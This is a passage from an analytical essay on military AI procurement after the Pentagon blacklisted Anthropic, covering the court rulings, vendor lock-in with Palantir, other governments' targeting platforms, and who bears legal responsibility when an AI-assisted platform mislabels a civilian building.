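Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the cases went to different courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The Pentagon could still reject Anthropic's terms and choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

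On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product in order to "deny" its function. The majority accepted that Anthropic probably acted with "noble intentions" but held that its motive did not matter, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does".

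The majority answered Anthropic's point about the kill switch by saying that even if Anthropic could not reach a model already on a military network, it influenced each new version through training, and the Pentagon could not use AI systems that stayed "trapped in amber". This fairly describes a supplier's power to change a product, and it applies to every company that trains a model, including those that replaced Anthropic.

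Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She pointed out that the statute lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", and concluded that it covers deceptive or subversive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. The majority's reading seems broad enough to cover almost any firm whose updates limit what its software can do, possibly including Palantir.

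The courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, while the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused a contract term. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law in her case, so the rulings can both stand.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In late November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to do so, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three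 major cases since 2018. No decision on the petition was public by early December, and the designation remained in force. Even if Anthropic won, the Pentagon would not have to put Claude back into MSS.

### What replacing Claude took

After the dispute began, Michael said that the Pentagon had been "single-threaded on one vendor", CSIS reports. He said that integrating a model with classified systems takes a lot of work, so he could not just turn on a few others. The department had signed agreements with four AI companies in 2025, but a second supplier under contract is little help in an emergency until its model runs on the right network.

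The Marine Corps dropped Claude from its use of MSS within weeks. Colonel Arlon Smith confirmed the decision to the defence publisher Janes in an interview on 20 March (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). Replacing Claude elsewhere took longer. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace it across classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). MSS had moved to other models by the 180-day deadline on 2 September, but some other classified systems had not. The Pentagon reportedly finished by early October, roughly seven months after the order.

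ChatGPT's release on GenAI.mil, a separate portal for unclassified work, was also late. OpenAI had expected it in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*), but it appeared on 31 August, along with Grok (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

*Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Palantir's Shyam Sankar told CBS that operations had not been hampered by the Pentagon's move away from Anthropic's models. He may be right, but his company had promised that models were interchangeable, and he gave no measurements. A useful comparison would show how long analysts took to answer the same questions before and after the change, and how often they were wrong.

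Anthropic refused new terms but offered to help with the transition, and the government ended the relationship. The Pentagon considered Claude a security risk but gave itself six months to stop using it, and reportedly used it through MSS in the war with Iran during that period. The delay was probably sensible, since removing the model overnight could have disrupted a campaign. It is also the clearest public evidence of how much the Pentagon depended on one supplier.

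Michael later told Vincent and other reporters that relying on one model would have been a mistake even without the dispute, because that model might have fallen behind its competitors.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In September 2025 Microsoft withdrew some services from a military customer. The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call had reported in August that Unit 8200, the Israeli signals intelligence unit that developed Lavender, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft opened a review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said Microsoft did not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians. The company continued its other work for the ministry, including cybersecurity.

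Anthropic and Microsoft both objected to mass surveillance. Anthropic tried to keep a restriction in a contract before the customer had broken it, while Microsoft enforced its existing terms after journalists had described how its services were being used. Smith said that Microsoft had examined its own business records and not the customer's content, which suggests that a supplier may know little about what a military does with general-purpose storage.

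The withdrawal may have had a limited effect on the surveillance. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved the data out of Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands within days of the August article and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. If so, the unit could change host in weeks, much faster than the Pentagon changed models. Stored recordings are easier to move than software that staff have built their work around, and the unit had some warning. The case shows that a company can restrict a state's intelligence service, but the restriction may achieve little if a competitor will take the customer.

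### A few large suppliers

Competition can protect a customer only if there are enough capable firms. Toh and Ayoub examined public data on Pentagon procurement and interviewed AI and defence experts. They found that contracts for technology companies specialising in AI had grown exponentially, particularly since 2020, and that Palantir and Anduril had increased their share of defence revenue faster than most comparable contractors.

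The method cannot capture classified spending, so the totals are incomplete. Fast growth also doesn't show dominance, since a firm that triples its share of defence spending from 0.1% to 0.3% is still small. In 2025 the Army gave Palantir an agreement worth up to $10 billion for data and AI tools. Even if the Army spent all of that in one year, it would be 1% of a $1 trillion defence budget. The number of firms that could take over a particular job matters more for dependence than a firm's share of spending. The Pentagon's shared cloud contract has four suppliers, while MSS has one main builder.

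The companies argue that interchangeable models limit lock-in. Palantir describes its software as "model-agnostic", and the replacement of Claude supports the claim. Stone (2026) reports in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* that generals and investors began calling small defence AI companies after the ban.

This is good evidence of competition among model makers, but weak evidence of competition to replace Palantir. If Claude, ChatGPT and Grok can all run inside MSS, the Pentagon can depend less on any one of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI and bargain harder with all three. But it still needs Palantir to connect whichever model it picks, and each new model makes the platform more useful, which can increase the Pentagon's dependence on Palantir.

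Having more suppliers also doesn't guarantee fewer restrictions. OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting and at first accepted the Pentagon's terms. It added limits on surveillance after pressure from its staff and the public, Scientific American reported. A customer with several suppliers can compare their restrictions, but those restrictions may end up similar.

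### What other governments chose

NATO bought its version of MSS in March 2025, about six months after setting out its requirements. A shared platform helps allied officers work from the same map, and few members could afford to build one alone. But NATO now depends on Palantir, a US company that is subject to US law and whose largest military customer is the US government. A dispute between the US and its allies could affect the platform even if Palantir wanted to stay neutral.

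The United Kingdom has gone further with Palantir. In September 2025 it announced a partnership in which the company would invest up to £1.5 billion in the country and the Ministry of Defence would look for work worth up to £750 million over five years. At the end of that year the ministry gave Palantir a contract worth about £240 million without a competition. Direct awards can save time when only one product fits, but the ministry doesn't find out what a rival would have charged.

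In December 2025 the Swiss magazine Republik published the findings of an internal Swiss army report that advised against Palantir's products. The report raised concerns that US authorities might gain access to Swiss data and that the army would depend on the company's specialists. Palantir disputed the account of how its software handles data. Dependence on specialists would be a concern with any complicated platform, but the concern about access is specific to a foreign supplier.

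France has used both domestic and foreign suppliers. Its armed forces commissioned a data platform, Artemis.IA, from the French companies Thales and Atos. Its domestic intelligence service, the DGSI, bought software from Palantir in 2016, after the 2015 terrorist attacks. Officials described the purchase as a temporary measure until a French product was ready, but in December 2025 the service renewed the contract for another three years. This is a better example of lock-in than any dispute with a supplier, because the DGSI wanted to leave and still had not done so after nine years. Buying from Thales and Atos avoids foreign control, but a French supplier could also become hard to replace.

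Ukraine has the most developed state-owned alternative. Years before the 2022 invasion, volunteers began building Delta, which combines reports from drones, satellites, sensors and soldiers on a shared map. The defence ministry took it over, the government formally adopted it in February 2023, and the ministry extended it across the defence forces in 2025. Ukrainian officials can change Delta's categories or add a new drone feed without a vendor's permission, and its developers get complaints directly from soldiers at the front.

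Even with Delta, Ukraine depends on foreign companies and allies. The government allowed Delta to run on cloud servers abroad, where Russian missiles can't reach them, and many units connect through Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Ukraine also uses Palantir's software and relies on allied intelligence. But the state controls the platform itself, whereas the United States, NATO and the United Kingdom buy theirs from Palantir. Other governments might struggle to copy this, because Ukraine had many programmers and a war that gave them a reason to work for the state.

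### Designing for replacement

Wei and Shu propose a design that would let a state use commercial models without depending on any one of them. Models would only produce analysis. Software owned by the state would choose which model gets each task, apply the military's rules, record what happened and send important decisions to a person. They define "decision sovereignty" as a state's control over policy, routing, versions, constraints, audit and final action. A military could meet the usual demand for a "human in the loop" and still lack decision sovereignty if a supplier determined which options that person saw.

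Their design would standardise the connections between models and the rest of the system. Suppose a command has 40 AI assistants and wants each to work with any of four models. Linking every assistant directly to every model takes 160 connections (40 × 4). With a common interface, each assistant and each model connects once, for a total of 44. Adding a fifth model then takes one new connection instead of 40. But staff would still have to test all 40 assistants with it, because two models can return answers in the same format and still rank different launchers as the most important.

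The argument is conceptual, as Wei and Shu acknowledge, and they publish no tests. They also promote a method of their own, the "Energetic Paradigm", and keep its inner workings secret. A ministry that bought it could end up with another system it can't fully inspect. The general principles don't depend on that product, though, and events have tested some of them:

| Proposal | Has anyone tried it? | Result |
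|---|---|---|
| Several models on one platform | Yes, in MSS | Replacement worked, but took months |
| A platform the state owns | Yes, Delta in Ukraine | In wide use, with foreign cloud and communications |
| State-owned software that controls vendors' models, as Wei and Shu describe | No public trial | Unknown |
| Moving MSS data and workflows to a rival platform | No public trial | Unknown |

The last row matters most to the Pentagon. A Marine Corps message describes the data and interfaces in MSS as the department's own. The department would need that ownership to move to another supplier, but it would also need the ontology, the ranking rules and the history of corrections in a form the new company could use.

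Wei and Shu suggest asking whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. Organisers of a Scarlet Dragon exercise could test this by switching off the main language model halfway through, doing the same with MSS on another day, and measuring how many targets staff still identified correctly. They could also give a rival firm a copy of the exercise data and see how long it took to rebuild the map, the links and the target list.

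Contracts could help in the meantime. If replacing a model takes seven months, the right to keep running the old version for a year would give staff time to switch. The D.C. Circuit is right that an old model gradually becomes less useful, but for a few months that may be a smaller problem than having no model. For the platform, the Pentagon could require Palantir to export everything in a usable form once a year, and could pay another company to check that the export works. Officials might be tempted to cut this yearly expense because its value would only become obvious in a dispute.

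## Who answers when the picture is wrong

A well-written contract can protect the Pentagon in a dispute with a supplier, but it does much less for people who die because a platform showed an officer something false.

Suppose a town has a bakery 90 metres from a militia's radio post, and the platform holds a record of each. An engineer at the company has set the platform to merge records of similar buildings less than 100 metres apart, which works well in open country. Here it merges the two records into one entry with the radio post's label and the bakery's coordinates. Because the entry appears to have two sources, the software ranks it third out of several hundred. An officer studies it for four minutes and approves a strike, and eleven people die in the bakery. Two months earlier, another customer had complained to the company about false merges in towns, but nobody told the officer's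 command.

### The state

The officer belongs to the armed forces, so the strike is legally an act of the state, whoever wrote the software. Under the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, which the United States has joined, a state is responsible for everything its forces do and may owe compensation if they break the convention's rules. A claimant has to show that the strike broke the law of armed conflict, but doesn't have to prove that any one soldier committed a crime.

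An honest mistake does not always violate the law of war. *The Iranian School Strike* (Rona, 2026) examines the possible violations at Minab, and its reasoning also fits the bakery. The ban on deliberately attacking civilians probably doesn't apply, because the officer thought the building was military. The rule against excessive civilian harm probably doesn't apply either, because the officer expected no civilian deaths to weigh against the military gain. That leaves the duty to take feasible precautions, which includes doing everything feasible to verify a target. This duty appears in Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts the duty as customary law.

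Lawyers disagree about how much "feasible" demands. Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, takes it to mean everything practically possible. According to Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, the Pentagon's manual on the law of war is more lenient. The manual's test is whether people acted in good faith on the information they had, and poor judgement alone is not a violation. Since 2023 the manual has also instructed forces to presume that a building is civilian unless the available information indicates otherwise.

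Under the US reading, an officer who had four minutes and an entry that seemed to have two sources may have taken enough care. The state may still have fallen short, because the duty of care covers everyone involved in an attack, and senior people can do more than junior ones. For example, a headquarters that had used the platform for a year could have tested the merging rule by running it on a map of any town and counting the mistakes.

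In an interview for the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), researcher Marta Bo argues that failing to configure a targeting platform to use recent data would itself breach the duty of precaution. The same reasoning would apply to the merging distance if military planners could see and change it. If the company alone could do so, the breach would be the earlier decision to rely on a setting that nobody in the military had tested.

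Lack of time to verify a target is a weak excuse when the state chose how fast to strike. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI left fewer opportunities at Minab for the verification the law requires.

The militia had duties too, because defenders must protect civilians under their control from the dangers of military operations. Boothby points out that Iran should not have put a school next to a military compound. But the attacker must still check, even when a militia puts its radio post near a bakery.

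Enforcement is the weakest part of state responsibility. States owe this responsibility to each other, so the bakers' relatives would depend on their own government to make a claim. An international court could hear the claim only if it had jurisdiction. Human Rights Watch says in *Iran* that a state that breaks the laws of war must investigate and make full reparation, including compensation and rehabilitation. The United States has usually made *ex gratia* payments instead. Kumar says these payments admit no wrongdoing and are not intended to meet that standard.

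### Legal review before use

A legal review might have found the merging rule before the software entered service. Article 36 of the same protocol requires member states to check whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break international law. The United States reviews its weapons under its own policy.

It is unclear whether such reviews have to cover decision-support software. A platform that ranks buildings injures nobody by itself, so a government could treat it like a radio or a map. But a "method of warfare" could include how a force chooses its targets, in which case software that changes this would need a review. The broader reading fits the purpose of the rule better, since an error in merging data can cause as many deaths as a faulty missile.

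Merging records is not inherently unlawful, as using poison is, so a lawyer who asked only whether the software was legal would probably approve it. A review would be more useful if engineers helped assess how often the software makes mistakes in the places where the army will use it.

### The officer, the commander and the engineer

Criminal liability depends much more on what each person knew. A war crime requires a serious violation committed "willfully". International tribunals have generally taken this to include recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustifiable risk. In the Galić case in 2003, for example, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that someone who recklessly attacks civilians acts willfully. The US military generally requires a deliberate act, Kumar reports. The difference could decide the officer's case:

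| What the officer knew | Legal description | War crime if recklessness is enough? | War crime on the usual US military view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing suggested a bad merge | Honest mistake | No | No |
| A recent image was available, but the officer did not think to open it | Negligence | Not by itself | No |
| A warning said the match was weak, and the officer approved anyway | Recklessness | Possibly | Probably not |
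| The building was a bakery | Intent | Yes | Yes |

The line between negligence and recklessness is blurry, and Bo argues that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of recklessness or even intent. US investigators took a narrower view after American forces repeatedly struck a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. They found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but said that "war crimes" typically referred to intentional acts.

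Rona argues that failing to take precautions can still be a crime under the US War Crimes Act. The act incorporates an old treaty rule that attackers must take all necessary steps to spare hospitals and buildings devoted to religion, art, science or charity. Schools aren't on that list, so he has to argue that a school fits one of its categories, which is plausible for a school but much less so for a bakery. His point that a later administration could prosecute is stronger, because the act has no time limit for war crimes that cause death.

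A commander can be guilty of a subordinate's crime without having ordered it. Prosecutors must show that the commander had effective control over the subordinate, had the required knowledge, and failed to prevent or punish the crime. The International Criminal Court's statute covers a military commander who "should have known", which might include one who never asked how the platform merges buildings. Other tribunals have required that the commander already had information pointing to the crime. But if the subordinate made an honest mistake, there is no underlying crime, so command responsibility does not apply.

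Prosecutors could still accuse the commander of personal recklessness. Suppose tests had shown that one target in 500 was a civilian building mislabelled by a merge. Each officer could truthfully say that a given target was 99.8% likely to be free of this error. A commander who approved 1,000 targets should have expected about two such errors. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one was 86% (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰). Any large campaign carries some risk of error, so this figure alone doesn't prove recklessness. But a commander who knew the risk and refused an easy safeguard, such as holding back every merged entry in a town, would be more culpable than the officer.

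The engineer is even less likely to be criminally liable. To convict someone of aiding a war crime, a prosecutor must prove that a crime occurred and that the person knew about it, and this engineer chose the distance with open country in mind. If managers had hidden the customer's complaint to keep the contract, the government might sue the company for fraud, but any money recovered would normally go to the government, not the relatives.

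### Suing the company

The relatives would have little chance of winning a suit against the US government, because Congress has kept it immune from claims arising out of combat. They could try to sue the company for negligence, arguing that a careful supplier would have tested the rule in towns or passed on the complaint.

The company would probably start with the government contractor defence, which comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine pilot had drowned after a helicopter crash, and his father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward, but the government's contract required it to open outward. The Supreme Court held that a supplier has a defence if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government about the dangers.

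Justice Clarence Thomas restated the limits of this defence in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). The defence generally doesn't cover a stock product or a fault that the specifications didn't address. Thomas repeated an example from *Boyle*, in which the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, so the maker must still include any safety features state law requires. The merging rule is like the air conditioner if the Pentagon only asked for software that combines reports. If Pentagon engineers approved the 100-metre distance in writing, it is more like the hatch. Even then, the company could lose the defence because it did not pass on the complaint.

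*Hencely* also narrowed a defence based on combat. In 2016 a Taliban operative working for a subcontractor of Fluor, a military contractor, blew himself up at a US base in Afghanistan. Winston Hencely, a soldier badly injured when he confronted him, sued Fluor for failing to supervise the bomber. Lower courts dismissed the claim, reasoning that the government's immunity for combat activities also barred suits against contractors working under military command. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three, allowing such protection only where the contractor's conduct can reasonably count as the military's own.

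In the bakery case, the military gave the approval but may not have chosen the figure of 100 metres. Fluor had allegedly broken its instructions, but a software company with a vague contract might not have broken any. The majority's objection to shielding conduct the government "neither ordered nor authorized" seems to extend to conduct the contract does not mention, but the Court did not have to decide such a case. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) explains that Congress could change the rule by restoring broad protection, limiting it to contractors following specific orders, or removing it.

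A court might also refuse to judge the case under the political question doctrine, which bars judicial review of some discretionary executive decisions (Orrick, *District Court Dismisses ATS Claim*, 2016). The company's best argument would be that the officer should have looked longer than four minutes, or that commanders should have set a slower pace. A jury would then have to decide whether those military decisions were reasonable. In his *Hencely* dissent, Justice Samuel Alito warned of trials in which lawyers cross-examine commanders and demand sensitive documents.

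The last obstacle is the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. The relatives would need the original intelligence records and the platform's logs to prove the bad merge, and both are likely to be classified. If the two sides could not argue the case without them, a judge might dismiss it.

### The Abu Ghraib verdict

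For 21 months, one case suggested that victims could overcome all these obstacles. Three Iraqis sued CACI in 2008 over their abuse at Abu Ghraib prison, where the company's interrogators worked alongside US soldiers. The first jury could not agree, but in November 2024 a second awarded each man $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages, a total of $42 million, as Fortune (2024) reported.

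An appeals court upheld the verdict in March 2026. According to Just Security's *Fourth Circuit Affirms $42 Million Jury Verdict in Abu Ghraib Case*, the judges held that CACI could not share the government's immunity because it had not argued that the government authorised the specific acts. They rejected the political question defence because courts can decide whether conduct was lawful, even if they cannot always decide whether a military judgement was reasonable. They also rejected the state secrets argument because the trial had revealed no secrets and CACI had still been able to contest the main allegations.

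The verdict no longer stands. The men had sued under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners bring certain claims in US courts for breaches of international law. In *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe*, decided on 23 June 2026, the majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that courts may not create new claims under that law. The facts of that case were closer to the use of AI platforms than those of Abu Ghraib, because the plaintiffs said Cisco had developed surveillance technology that helped the Chinese government find and arrest them for their religious beliefs.

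On 28 August, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit reversed its earlier decision and ordered the case dismissed in *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology, Incorporated* (2026). *Cisco* had left room for claims matching three eighteenth-century offences, including piracy. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026), the Iraqis argued that CACI resembled a pirate because it had sought profit through cruelty, without a state's authority and outside any foreign state's control. The court rejected the comparison. According to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Iraqis Tortured at Abu Ghraib Ask Supreme Court to Restore Historic Verdict* (2026), the Iraqis asked the Supreme Court on 30 November to restore the verdict. The request was still pending in early December.

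A victory for the Iraqis against CACI would do little to help the bakers' relatives. CACI had supplied people who dealt with the prisoners directly, and torture is illegal whatever a commander's reasons for it. Photographs of the abuse were public, and the jury could read official investigations of it. The engineer, however, never met the bakers and broke no absolute prohibition, and a soldier made the final decision. The relatives would therefore need ordinary negligence law, for which *Hencely* matters more than the CACI case. They might also have to wait a long time, since the Iraqis waited 16 years for a verdict.

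### The responsibility gap

The officer trusted the entry, the engineer never saw the target, the commander did not know about the rule, and the company may have followed its contract. Many people helped to cause the deaths, but none seems fully answerable, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. Devitt's conditions for moral blame show how such a gap can arise. A person must understand the situation, be able to intervene and be free to choose, and a misinformed person is not to blame unless they caused their own ignorance. The officer could have stopped the strike but was misinformed, and the engineer who knew the rule had no chance to intervene.

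Rona adds that spreading responsibility is itself dangerous, because people who are hard to hold accountable have less incentive to prevent mistakes.

The opposing view is that the state and its commanders were responsible all along, and that the difficulty is proving it or finding someone willing to act. Human Rights Watch rejected the idea that Minab was a "blameless mistake", even if nobody meant to hit a school. Bo treats the opacity of AI systems mainly as an obstacle to investigators that better records could reduce. Kumar describes a lack of will, noting that US inquiries into earlier strikes looked at the rules of engagement but did not investigate possible war crimes.

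Much of this disagreement comes from using one word for several kinds of responsibility. The state's legal responsibility has no gap, since it does not depend on finding a guilty individual. The gap in criminal responsibility is deliberate. Rona, who helped draft the International Criminal Court's definitions of crimes, says the drafters excluded failures of precaution because the standard was too vague to punish. An officer misled by a paper map would not usually have been a war criminal either. Software widens this gap by giving more people a good excuse for not knowing. Völkerrechtsblog therefore warns against separating "human error" from the systems that shape intelligence and decisions.

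The political scientist Neta Crawford, whose distinction Devitt adopts, separates genuine accidents from civilian deaths that an organisation's own rules and procedures regularly produce. If one target in 500 is a bad merge, each wrong strike looks like an accident, but two such strikes in every thousand targets are a predictable result of the system. Crawford would hold the military organisation itself morally responsible for those. Some philosophers object that an organisation cannot feel guilt, but it can change a setting or pay compensation.

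The public may blame the officer anyway. Devitt worries that operators will become "moral crumple zones", absorbing blame for faulty systems as the front of a car absorbs a crash, while designers and senior officials escape it. The argument is theoretical, and US practice only partly supports it, because Kumar reports that the Pentagon has disciplined personnel in only a few such cases. But an operator who avoids formal punishment may still suffer guilt or public anger. Devitt suggests interviewing operators about which decisions they feel responsible for. The military would have a warning before anyone died if officers answered that "the system chose the building".

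### What each remedy would fix

Nobody can say who accepted the 100-metre rule. To avoid this in future, one engineer and one officer could sign for every setting that affects a target's identity, location or rank, and record where they had tested it. An investigator would then know whom to ask, and the signers would have a reason to consider how the setting works in towns. This would not compensate the relatives, however. If the Pentagon gave the job to a junior officer with no power to delay the software, that officer could also become another person blamed for failures they could not prevent.

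A warranty would stop the company from arguing that its contract set no standard for accuracy. The company could promise fewer than one false merge in 10,000 records on test data that included towns, and agree to pay the government if it broke that promise. But precise specifications approved by the government are also part of the contractor defence, so a clause that protected the Pentagon could make it harder for the relatives to sue. The Pentagon could ask the company to waive that defence as a condition of the contract.

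The company would charge for the extra risk. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that contractors were poised to reconsider their pricing after *Hencely*. A company that expected a 2% chance each year of a $50 million claim would need to add at least $1 million a year to its price. The higher price could be worth paying if the liability led the company to test more carefully. But the company might also ask the government to cover its losses, as CACI tried to do in court, and if the government agreed, the company would lose most of its incentive to do that testing.

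A duty to report errors would have got the customer's complaint to the people who needed it. If the company had been required to tell every customer within two days about a fault that could mislabel targets, the officer's command could have turned off merging in towns. A commander who had received the report could no longer claim ignorance. The company would benefit too, since warning the government helps to establish the contractor defence. Such a duty would have to come from a contract or national law. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI does not cover national defence (Piper, 2025, *Palantir and the rule of law*).

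Compensation without proof of fault would help the relatives most, because they would have to show only that the strike killed civilians and would not need to obtain secret records. Congress has already replaced ordinary lawsuits in other areas. The U.S. Supreme Court mentioned two examples in *Hencely*. One scheme sends claims by military contractors' employees through an administrative process, and the other protects contractors from suits over atomic weapons tests.

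If taxpayers covered every payment, though, neither the company nor the commander would lose anything by repeating the mistake. The government could pay the relatives first, then recover part of the money from the company if it had broken a warranty. The relatives would not have to wait while the government and the company argued over classified evidence that both could already see.
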